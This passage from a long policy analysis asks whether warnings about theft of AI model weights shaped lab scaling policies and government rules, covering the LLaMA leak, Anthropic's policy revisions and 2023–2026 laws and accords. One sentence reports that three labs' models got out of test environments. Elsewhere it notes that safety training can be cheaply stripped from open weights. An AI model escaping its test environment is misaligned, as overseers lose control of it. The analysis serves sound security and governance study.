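The leak is also good evidence against long access lists. Ladish told AXRP that a leak was predictable once thousands of researchers had the files, and that Meta had probably known this. By the same arithmetic as in Nevo's example, keeping the overall risk of a leak to 5% among 1,000 independent recipients would require each to have at most about a one in 20,000 chance of leaking. An application form can't show that a stranger is that unlikely to leak the files.

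Meta had also offered an earlier model, OPT-175B, on request under similar terms, and it had not leaked by the time LLaMA did. It was probably less tempting, because it was much larger than LLaMA, and Touvron and colleagues did not consider it competitive with the best models.

The leak supports the warnings about how quickly a thief could use stolen weights. The earlier example of a careful developer assumed this would take a month, and hobbyists needed about a week with LLaMA. But the hobbyists had small files and Meta's published code, and they only wanted to run the model for themselves.

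The leak has almost no bearing on the main warning, which was that labs could not keep out state attackers. It does not show how much any state wanted a lab's weights, or how well Meta protected the models it kept to itself. It is also little evidence for or against Karnofsky's argument, because Meta was not holding LLaMA back to finish safety work and had already published a detailed account of how it trained the model. Unlike a state, the leaker wanted everybody to have the files, so the leak became public within hours.

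### Llama 2

On 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the leak, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, free for research and commercial use (Meta, 2023). The release included versions tuned for conversation, which Meta's staff and outside testers had tested for faults. The company reported more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model. It argued that open release was safer because a whole community could test the models and fix problems quickly.

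The Llama 2 licence required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, which Fortune (2023) described as a move to lock out rivals. It also forbade using Llama 2 or its output to improve other large language models. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* rejected Meta's description of the model as open source because of the user threshold and a list of prohibited uses. These terms might restrain large companies but would do little to deter spammers.

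Like Ladish, other researchers found that removing safety training from open weights was cheap, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several similar studies.

The leak is a poor example of harm because from July anyone could legally get Llama 2, a newer model from Meta. The leak's own contribution to misuse was therefore probably limited to a few months, unless it also pushed Meta towards open release. Enthusiasm for the leaked model may have contributed to that decision, but there is no direct evidence that it was decisive. Yann LeCun told a conference that September that he had argued for open release inside the company because he expected language models to become basic infrastructure. If the leak was decisive, its effects, good or bad, were much larger than a few months of unauthorised use.

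Meta's decision to give the weights away does not prove that they were harmless, either, because the company had commercial reasons to do so. By November 2024, Fortune (2024) was describing Llama as the core of Meta's new strategy.

### Assessments from 2025 and 2026

*Position* (2025), a paper proposing a legal requirement for frontier labs to release small versions of their models, gives the most favourable later account. It treats the spread of the LLaMA family as a natural experiment. More than 60 peer-reviewed studies had used Llama derivatives to work on safety problems, and some of the resulting tools were later useful for proprietary models. Meta reported no measurable loss of revenue from its paid service.

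As an experiment, this has two large gaps. The figures cover 2023 to 2025, but most of the activity they count followed from open releases rather than the leak, and there is no comparison with a world in which Meta kept the weights closed. The paper also counts citations, downloads and studies but not frauds, so it can't show that the benefits outweighed the harm.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, an economics paper from December 2025, is more neutral. It recounts how Meta first fought the spread of the weights and then released its next model openly, and says that the two releases spurred many variants. It also finds that open-weight models have multiplied faster than closed ones since 2023. This finding doesn't show whether the leak started the trend or was an early sign of something that was coming anyway.

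The leak's clearest legacy may be software for running models at home. Willison (2026) wrote that it was hard to overstate the influence on that field of Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp. Many of the first people to try llama.cpp presumably had no approval from Meta, and without the leaked files they would have had much less to run on it.

None of these accounts identifies a serious harm that depended on the leak. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, even Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries about catastrophic risk from AI, expected the direct effects of a far larger Llama model in 2024 to be positive on the whole. He was more concerned that it would help America's rivals, and that habits formed by releasing harmless models would make it difficult to withhold a dangerous one. Meta has continued to publish weights, and Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranks its latest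 release, from October 2026, as the strongest open model made in America. The fact that little harm followed from a 2023 model that fits on a laptop is weak evidence about the risks of releasing models that strong.

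## Whether the warnings shaped developers' safety policies

Between July and December 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published three documents about protecting their most capable models. Two were scaling policies, which tie security and other safeguards to what a model can do. The AI safety community had been asking for something like this, and several people who had given the warnings knew the labs well. But the companies had other reasons to guard their models' weights, and they credited other people in the documents.

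### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised in 2023

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (25 July 2023) argued that labs must protect frontier models "to levels far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies". Its main proposal was two-party control. No employee would have standing access to critical systems, and anyone who needed access would have to ask a colleague, give a business reason, and accept a time limit. In Nevo's example of 50 employees, requiring two people instead of one cuts the chance of a leak from 64% to about 26%. Anthropic thought even a small lab could adopt two-party control, though it was still putting it in place itself.

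The statement included no capability threshold or promise to stop any particular kind of attacker. Anthropic hoped that cooperating more closely with government, as banks already do, would help labs guard against highly resourced hackers.

Anthropic (2023) was more specific in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic put its best model, Claude 2, at ASL-2 and promised to defend such models against opportunistic attackers. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already made possible, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic's provisional test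 for those signs was whether the model could complete at least half of a set of tasks, with ten attempts at each.

At ASL-3, Anthropic promised security that would make non-state attackers unlikely to steal the weights and prevent states from doing so "without significant expense". In a footnote, it excluded about ten non-state groups with a state's backing or resources from the first category. Anthropic said it would consider measures against those groups, and against states, at higher levels.

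Anthropic promised only to make theft expensive for states, and did not say how expensive. According to figures RAND published later, a standard state operation can cost up to $10 million, so an expense that looks significant to a company might be routine for an intelligence agency. Ladish and Heim had asked for much more. Anthropic came close to their request in its early guess about ASL-4, where theft would be "prohibitively costly for state-level actors" even with help from many employees and the model itself. Anthropic thought this might take several years of planning and the kind of rooms and software that protect top-secret American information.

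Anthropic also promised to pause training if a model was about to need stronger security than the company had in place. It set its tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective computing power at which it expected real danger, and it would test again after every fourfold increase. A model that narrowly passed one test would therefore be at most four times past the trigger at the next, still short of the danger point. If a model overshot anyway, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. In 2022, Wiblin had asked DasSarma whether labs should simply not train models they couldn't protect, and Anthropic had now adopted that policy, at least on paper.

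OpenAI published its own version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023. It rated models from low to critical in four areas: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy. A "high" rating in any area would trigger stronger security. A model would rate high for weapons, for example, if it gave meaningfully better help to someone with introductory undergraduate training who wanted to create such a threat. OpenAI based the trigger on a model's abilities before any safeguards, because it wanted to prevent people from getting round those safeguards by stealing the model.

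In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI did not say which attackers its security would stop. It left that decision to its security team, though a worked example about persuasion suggested that the "relevant actors" would probably include foreign disinformation groups. It also listed measures that the trigger "might require", such as reducing the number of people with access. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was very happy that the framework existed but found it very vague in places and thought some of its thresholds were too high. The vagueness matters a good deal for security, because a company can hardly break a security commitment that doesn't specify which attackers it covers.

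| Document | What triggers stronger security | Attackers it should stop | Attackers left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's statement, July 2023 | No trigger; covers all frontier models | Not specified | None named |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, September 2023 | Serious help with catastrophic misuse, or early signs of self-replication | Hackers, terrorists and industrial spies | About ten state-backed groups; for states, theft need only be expensive |
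| OpenAI's framework, December 2023 | A "high" rating in any of four areas, before safeguards | "Relevant actors", as OpenAI judges | None named |

### The people who link the essays to the labs

Ladish and Mann, who were Anthropic's security team when the 2022 essay appeared, are the most obvious link between the warnings and Anthropic's policies. But Ladish says in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that he left Anthropic in 2022, months before the company published either of its 2023 documents. By early 2024 Jason Clinton, who had long experience at Google, was leading the team. Anthropic said in its July statement that large technology companies already used two-party control widely, so staff from those companies could easily have brought the idea to Anthropic.

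Anthropic may also have influenced the essay. Ladish worked on security there before he published anything on the subject with Heim, so the essay may reflect concerns that people at the company already had.

Muehlhauser had more formal power, because he was on Anthropic's board when he recommended strict security rules in April 2023. Under the September policy, the board had to approve any later changes. No public record shows what he said about security as a board member.

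Karnofsky's warnings match a developer's policy most closely. In *What AI companies can do today to help*, published seven months before Anthropic's policy, he suggested that companies adopt fill-in-the-blank standards that name a dangerous ability and add that "if we observe this we will take safety and security measures such as" the ones they had chosen. He also wanted companies to decide in advance when they would stop training more powerful models and when extremely costly security would be worth paying for. Anthropic's policy dealt with all of this.

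Karnofsky's wife worked at Anthropic, so he and the people there probably knew each other's ideas. He wrote in the same essay that he could name more than one AI company that had made a serious effort at each of his main suggestions, so he may partly have been describing existing plans.

He also differed from Anthropic in thinking that such commitments should generally be non-binding, because nobody can predict the future in enough detail to write binding ones. Anthropic's 2023 policy was stricter because it included a promise to pause.

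There are smaller similarities too. Anthropic worried about a "malicious or careless actor" deploying a stolen model, much like the careless thief Karnofsky described. It planned to restrict knowledge of its training techniques to those who needed it, as Yudkowsky had wanted labs to do. It also reasoned that a thief could almost certainly remove a model's safety training for less than 1% of the cost of training the model, so it would judge a model by its underlying abilities. None of these ideas was unique to the essayists, and a competent security team could have reached them independently.

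### Whom the companies credited

Anthropic thanked ARC Evals (now METR), which tests models for dangerous abilities, for "substantial advice and collaboration". It described its commitments as being in the spirit of a framework that ARC Evals was developing with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. OpenAI linked to ARC Evals' page on scaling policies and encouraged other companies to adopt similar policies. These acknowledgments are much better evidence of where the if-then form came from than a resemblance to Karnofsky's essay. They weaken the case that the essays mattered, but not the case that the community did, because Christiano was part of the same community as Karnofsky.

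For the security measures themselves, Anthropic credited the team then writing RAND's report, whom it had consulted. The essayists' ideas could have reached Anthropic through that team. RAND thanks Heim and Karnofsky for help with editing, reviewing and strategic thinking, and names Christiano and Clinton among the experts who contributed. But RAND finished the report in 2024, and Heim and Karnofsky may have helped only after Anthropic had published its policy. Clinton was advising RAND while running security at a company that used RAND's advice, so it is hard to say who influenced whom. Ladish said in his 2024 talk that conversations with two members of the RAND team had influenced his own thinking a lot.

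The influence of government pressure is easier to see in the wording of the policies. Anthropic promised to limit access to its weights to people "whose job function requires it". According to VentureBeat, Meta made the same promise in nearly the same words, though it was not a follower of the AI safety community. The most likely common source is the voluntary commitments that both companies made to the White House on 21 July 2023, four days before Anthropic's security statement. Anthropic cites those commitments in its policy, as does OpenAI in its framework. OpenAI (2023) had also used an October progress report on the commitments, written for the British government's AI summit, to announce that it was developing the framework.

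The companies also had commercial reasons. Anthropic said it would treat the weights of its existing models as "core intellectual property", even though it did not think that possessing them alone posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Ladish thought commercial incentives might be enough to take companies to SL3, and perhaps some of them to SL4. Such incentives are consistent with a commitment to stop criminals and industrial spies but not states. They do not explain why security should depend on whether a model can help someone make a weapon, since the model costs the same to train either way. They also do not explain a promise to stop training, since a company that stopped could lose its place in the market.

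The LLaMA leak is the least supported explanation for the policies. Neither Anthropic's July statement nor OpenAI's framework mentions it. RAND does cite it, along with a January 2024 leak from the French company Mistral, as a case of a leading model being leaked irreversibly. The leak may therefore have helped persuade the people who advised Anthropic, and it presumably made the subject easier to raise with executives.

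### What would count as proof

No one who wrote one of the policies has publicly testified that the essays influenced it, which would be the best evidence. There is also no public example of a policy citing one of the essays or of a draft changing after an essay circulated, either of which would be good evidence. Ladish's recollections establish who worked on security in 2022, but he does not claim that the essay led to any particular promise. Anthropic (2026) says the company wanted its first policy to force it to treat safeguards as a condition of launching models, encourage rivals to do the same, and build agreement about the risks, but does not mention the essays.

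The personal ties between the essayists and the labs are only weak evidence that the essays made a real difference, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the odds that they did are even before considering the evidence. There is a 90% chance of finding ties like these if the essays made a difference and, in so small a field, a 70% chance if they didn't. The ties therefore raise the probability only from 50% to 56%. Suppose also that influential essays would be cited 30% of the time and uninfluential ones 1% of the time. The lack of a citation then lowers the probability to 48%, while a single citation would have raised it to more than 97%.

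More plausibly, the essays helped put state attackers and model weights on the agenda of a small group of people, some of whom then advised or worked for the labs. Nobody outside those labs can tell whether the policies would have looked different without the essays. The labs' promises, however, are on record. On defence against states, which Ladish and Heim cared about most, Anthropic gave a price and a sketch of later plans, while OpenAI offered nothing specific.

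### What became of Anthropic's promises

Anthropic had expected its ASL-3 requirements to become relevant within a year or two. It first activated them in May 2025, 20 months after publishing the policy. Its report on the activation lists security measures including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, two-party authorisation, and controls on the software that staff may run. The report describes the measures as protection against non-state attackers, as the company had promised in 2023.

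In the same month, however, Anthropic narrowed the promise. The previous version of its policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Version 2.2, dated 14 May, excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. Sophisticated insiders included anyone who had standing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access.

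Anthropic called this a minor revision. But Nevo's calculation was about employees with access to the weights, and RAND's SL3 covers insiders. After the change, a company could meet the ASL-3 standard without adequate protection against a disloyal engineer stealing the weights. The two-party rule would still make such a theft harder, so the change is better evidence of what Anthropic was willing to guarantee than of how well it was protected.

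The larger change came on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and divided its safeguards into those it would adopt whatever its rivals did and those it recommended for the whole industry. It said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. The table shows the parts of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, that are relevant to weight theft. That version took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December.

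| What a model can do | What Anthropic plans for itself | What it recommends for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Stand in for the rare experts needed to make new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
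| Automate AI research, or make AI progress twice as fast | "Moonshot" research on security, and AI review of logs from all critical development work | Security roughly in line with SL4, with controls on even the most privileged staff |

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. ASL-3 had been practical to meet, but one company alone might be unable to meet some of the higher requirements. For example, Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. Forum readers had made much the same argument against Ladish and Heim in 2022.

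Anthropic also did not want to fall behind less careful rivals. In its 2023 policy, it had already said it might loosen its restrictions if, for example, a rogue state was scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In 2026 it treated the behaviour of ordinary competitors as a general reason not to promise too much.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz welcomed the policy's reference to SL4 and its recommendation that developers guard against insiders, including the chief executive. But both appear in the part of the policy that Anthropic has not promised to follow. For a model that could automate AI research, Anthropic's own plan is to complete ambitious security research, which may not make it able to stop a state.

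The recommendation for that kind of model is also weaker than it first appears. Anthropic says a developer should be able to argue that stealing the weights would give even teams backed by leading states no significant power to cause a catastrophe, and estimates that this would take roughly SL4. But SL4 is meant to stop only standard state operations, and a model that could automate AI research would surely be a top priority for states. The strongest states have no enforceable safety agreement. If they joined one, the gap would narrow, because Anthropic would not require developers to treat parties to the agreement as threats to one another's weights.

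Anthropic has replaced the old commitments with a published roadmap of security goals, and it grades its own progress towards them. In the first version of the new policy, the company said it would try not to weaken goals simply because it had missed them. It also promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and its first report includes an appendix on weight security. Outsiders could learn more from these reports than from the 2023 policy, although Anthropic can redact them. The obvious objection is that the company now risks only embarrassment if it misses a goal, whereas it was previously supposed to stop training if it missed a requirement.

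The new arrangement is close to the non-binding commitments that Karnofsky recommended in 2023, and he was working at Anthropic by the time of the change. The revision loosened the promises, and it is the best candidate, if there is one, for a case where an essayist visibly influenced a lab's policy.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the April 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are enough, senior management can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI still decides for itself how much protection a dangerous model needs, which was the main feature of the 2023 version.

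OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a separate section on security risk management and sets risk tiers for hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Anthropic reports that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish similar frameworks, so companies that once wrote them voluntarily now have legal reasons to keep them.

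According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy, which Anthropic counts as a success of that policy. The two rivals may well have copied the idea, but by then they had also faced the same governments and read the same advice from ARC Evals. Timing alone can't separate these influences, just as it can't isolate the influence of Karnofsky's essay.

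Anthropic has since shown that it will sometimes delay a release when no binding rule requires it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported on 30 November that the company was holding back its newest model while researchers developed new protections. Dario Amodei said the delay could grow longer if Anthropic was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The announced purpose was to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, not to prevent theft of the model. Delaying a release does little to prevent theft, because the weights already exist and a thief has more to gain from a model that nobody else can use yet.

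## Whether governments acted on the warnings

In April 2023 Muehlhauser suggested that the American government require developers of frontier models to have strict cyber, physical and personnel security. By early November the White House had issued two documents that dealt with protecting model weights, and the British government had issued one. Each included part of what Muehlhauser had suggested, but none required labs to meet any particular standard for protecting their weights.

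### What three documents of 2023 asked of labs

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text of the voluntary commitments of July 2023. Companies promised to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model ...". They would limit access to the weights to people whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". Eight more companies made the same promise that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

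The insider-threat programme had to match the protection a company gave its most valuable trade secrets. This was a commercial standard, weaker than the one Karnofsky wanted. The commitments did not mention state attackers.

The commitments also applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, so they did not cover the weights of GPT-4 and Claude 2. They protected only unreleased weights, which meant a company could still publish its models, as Meta had done with Llama 2 three days earlier. The White House meant the commitments to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, and called them a first step towards binding obligations.

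President Biden's executive order of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) was binding on companies, but it only required them to report information. Developers of "dual-use foundation models", roughly general-purpose models capable enough to pose serious security risks, had to tell the government who owned and possessed the weights, and describe "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights". They also had to describe how they protected training against "sophisticated threats", the closest this part of the order came to mentioning states. A lab with poor defences could have complied by reporting them truthfully. The reporting requirements did not cover personnel security, the third item on Muehlhauser's list.

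The reporting duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest LLaMA model took about 5.5 × 10²³, roughly 1/180 of that threshold, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token of training text. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days. The cluster requirement partly met another of Muehlhauser's requests, that the government track large collections of chips.

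The UK government published the fullest advice, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), on 27 October, just before its AI summit. It recommended protecting AI assets, including model weights, with "proportionate cyber, physical and personnel security measures", the same three kinds that Muehlhauser had named. It also advised labs to screen everyone with access, including contractors, make the board responsible for security, and hold suppliers to the labs' own standards. It listed hostile states among the threats to consider.

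The British guidance also suggested that labs assess risks before training a model, because somebody might steal a dangerous one, and prepare to pause development if safeguards weren't ready. But the guidance said it "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted", and it left each lab to judge which measures applied.

| Document | Cyber | Physical | Personnel | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
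| US commitments, July 2023 | Yes | A "secure environment", not defined | Limited access and insider detection | None |
| US order, October 2023 | Report measures | Report measures | Not listed | Compulsory reporting, no minimum standard |
| UK guidance, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes, including screening | None |

### What replaced the American order

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). The reports went to the government rather than the public, so outsiders can't tell whether they led any lab to improve its defences.

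In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most capable closed models, a measure also on Muehlhauser's list. The new administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

Trump's officials remained concerned about theft. In their July 2025 plan, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan*, they told agencies to work with developers to protect AI from hackers and insiders. They also called for data centres that could resist the most capable states, which is the aim of RAND's SL5. Those data centres were for military and intelligence work, however, and the plan did not require labs to train or keep their commercial models in similar facilities.

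In June 2026 Trump signed a new order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order made it national policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but did not require developers to do so. It set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order's terms on cybersecurity and insider risk cover that access, but not how a lab guards its own copies the rest of the time.

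The order also states that this part of it does not authorise compulsory licensing, which Muehlhauser thought security requirements would need.

The details of the voluntary arrangement may be stricter. Officials had not published them by August, when Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) described reports that submitted models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and that employees, which Fortune took to mean the company's own staff, would have limited access. If so, a participating lab would follow access rules agreed with the government for up to 30 days, but someone could still steal the model before or after the review.

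Some outside experts also favoured helping companies over compelling them. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wrote that China's government could currently steal the most advanced American models, and that even developing the option to protect some model weights from nation states could take years. It wanted the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI centre to look for ways to make the highest levels of security achievable for companies, and defence research agencies to fund secure interfaces for models. Ladish had reached a similar view by 2024.

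Britain continued to rely on voluntary guidance. According to Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), the country asks developers in its 2025 code of practice to give confidential training data or model weights "proportionate protection". This is no more demanding than the 2023 advice.

### Binding rules in California and the European Union

California went further than the federal government in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. However, developers write their own security plans, which need not aim to stop any particular attacker.

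The law's reporting rule has a large gap because theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A lab would not have to report under this rule that a government had quietly copied its model and used it for research, although this is the theft that worried Karnofsky most. The law's effect will also depend on how officials apply it. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

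The European Union came closest to Muehlhauser's request. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing it is optional, but developers must meet the Act's requirement either way. Those that sign must state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any others they expect. The code exempts models less capable than one that anyone can already download, which fits Banerjee's argument about open-weight models.

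European developers and regulators still have to decide what counts as "adequate" security against a state. Under the code, a company that expects state attackers should include them in its security goal. A company that argued convincingly that states were not interested in its model could satisfy the wording by protecting against only criminals and insiders.

In June 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for a national law modelled on those of California, New York and Illinois. Its proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would require "cybersecurity and insider-threat protections to secure unreleased model weights", which is almost word for word what companies had promised the White House three years earlier. The law would make that promise enforceable without raising the standard. Companies would also have to report unauthorised access to sensitive weights, even if nobody was hurt.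 However, the proposal refers to incidents "involving deployed models", so a company might not have to report the theft of a model that it used only internally.

OpenAI wanted the federal law to override state laws on the same risks, so vague federal wording could replace more specific state rules. A U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft of the same date, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), defined mitigation as acceptable if it made a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under that test, a very useful model could pass with weaker security against weight theft than a less useful one would need.

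### Whether the White House accord covers theft

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document that sets out four layers of oversight. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee supervises the whole arrangement.

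The first layer treats cybersecurity as a risk that models pose to others, alongside biological and chemical threats. Companies should also make sure their models don't hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed that their own models had got out of test environments. None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, covers model theft.

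The accord creates no regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves".

Trump's AI task force set the first deadlines at a meeting on 3 December (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Each company must set up its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no penalty for missing the date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews.

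These later documents might still cover the security of model weights. A Chinese-language brief, CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), says the companies will publish a roadmap of technical controls, covering cybersecurity and biosecurity, by the end of the year and adopt minimum internal controls by the end of January. The brief does not mention weights, and the Chinese word it uses for these controls can mean either safety or security. Until the companies publish the details, an auditor has no stated reason to examine how well a lab guards its weights, so a lab could pass an audit with weak defences against spies.

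Limiting outgoing data to keep a model contained may also give some protection against theft. But an auditor who tested only the model's behaviour would not check those limits.

The audits may also have a more general weakness. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, claimed that the accord's plan for independent assessment had a giant loophole and asked who would audit the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited assessments of this kind and would gain from stricter rules, but the question is fair when companies choose and pay their own examiners.

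### How the requests fared

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (RAND, October 2025) compared four ways to improve security at AI developers. It weighed the risk that competition would undermine self-regulation against the risk that strict rules would slow innovation and shut out small firms.

| RAND's approach | Who sets the standard | Who has to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Government | Developers of high-risk models |
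| Government authorisation | Government | Developers that want federal customers |
| Industry consortium | Participating companies | Companies that want its certificate |
| Self-regulation with closer government help | Companies, with official advice | Nobody |

Muehlhauser had asked for the first approach. Federal policy in December 2026 is closest to the fourth. California's law falls between the two because the state enforces standards that companies write themselves. The second approach might be easier to adopt than the first, since a government can set conditions for its own purchases without regulating everyone. But a lab could avoid those conditions by giving up federal customers, and the labs with the weakest security might be the most willing to do so.

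The next table shows what became of the main requests in the United States, Britain and the EU.

| Request | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Compulsory cyber, physical and personnel security | Diluted: the EU requires "adequate" protection, California enforces companies' own plans, and there is no federal or British requirement |
| Security comparable to a national government's | Ignored: no legal duty on labs anywhere in the three |
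| Tracking of large computing clusters | Ordered in the US in 2023, revoked in 2025 |
| Export controls on the most capable models | Issued in the US in January 2025, dropped that May |
| Licensing of frontier models | Not adopted; the 2026 US order avoids it expressly |
| Funding for defensive security research | Partly met: the 2026 US order has officials look for grant money for AI that finds software flaws |

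The two American measures closest to Muehlhauser's list were executive actions, as is the 2026 order. A new president can cancel such actions without Congress's approval.

### How the warnings may have reached officials

People who worried about weight theft were in close contact with governments. In its 2024 study of model weights, RAND thanked Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser to Biden, and Chris Inglis, the first US National Cyber Director, along with Karnofsky and Heim. It also thanked Jade Leung, who had worked at GovAI and OpenAI before joining Britain's AI Safety Institute. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive and a co-author of the interim study, worked in the Biden White House until 2022 and was earlier the founding director of CSET, which Open Philanthropy paid to set up.

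These ties don't show who persuaded whom. Neuberger and Inglis knew a great deal about state hackers and may have taught RAND more than they learned from it. The full study also came out after all three 2023 documents, so only earlier drafts or conversations could have influenced them.

The evidence is better for the 2023 order. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting it. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million that year. People who were studying weight theft therefore quite likely had a say in the clause on weights, though they may have thought of it without the forum essays.

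Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 that the United States had to secure the whole AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the models on companies' servers. The White House had announced the voluntary commitments four days earlier, so his testimony can't have prompted them, though it might have contributed to the later executive order.

Governments had plenty of reasons of their own to act on security. The 2023 order cites a national emergency over malicious hacking declared in April 2015, seven years before Ladish and Heim's essay, and a later order about foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. Officials who had dealt with the theft of fighter designs and personnel records already knew that China might want to steal a valuable file. The July commitments also refer to trade secrets and core intellectual property, as one would expect from people used to dealing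 with industrial espionage.

Other passages look more like the AI safety community's work. Both the July commitments and the order call for tests of whether a model can replicate itself, which was not a traditional counterintelligence concern. The British guidance, which includes risk thresholds and preparations to pause, acknowledges help from research institutes, companies and civil society. The community's influence is therefore easier to see in these documents as a whole than in their security clauses.

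The Trump administration that took office in 2025 had little sympathy for the community and revoked the order it had most likely helped to shape, but it continued to treat theft by foreign adversaries as a problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety to AI security. This continuity suggests that by then American concern about theft did not depend on the essayists, but it doesn't show how much they contributed in 2023. The administration mostly dropped the essays' idea that a lab should have to prove its defences before building something dangerous.

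## How the warnings compare with events since 2023

The essays made five claims that later events can test. Their writers expected states to increasingly target AI labs, and doubted that commercial incentives would ever produce security able to stop a state. They thought such security would take years to build, and feared that a theft would give frontier capability to less careful actors. Ladish also expected labs to publish less. By December 2026, outsiders had broken into at least two leading labs, and Chinese developers had copied American models on a large scale through ordinary accounts, but as far as the public record shows, nobody had stolen a frontier model's weights.

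### The known break-ins

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of the company's latest AI work. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in 2024. The hacker did not reach core code, according to 21CTO's summary of the Times report, *Did a Hacker Breach OpenAI’s Internal AI Discussions?* Blaze Media's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023* reports that OpenAI had not disclosed the intrusion publicly because the hacker took no customer data. The Times also reported that OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

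A Google engineer copied trade secrets in 2022 and 2023, while the essayists were writing. *Situational Awareness* describes the material as key AI code that the engineer meant to take to China. Thiergart's *Security* mentions more than 500 documents about chip design. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted the engineer of economic espionage, which means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors don't have to show that the government asked for the theft.

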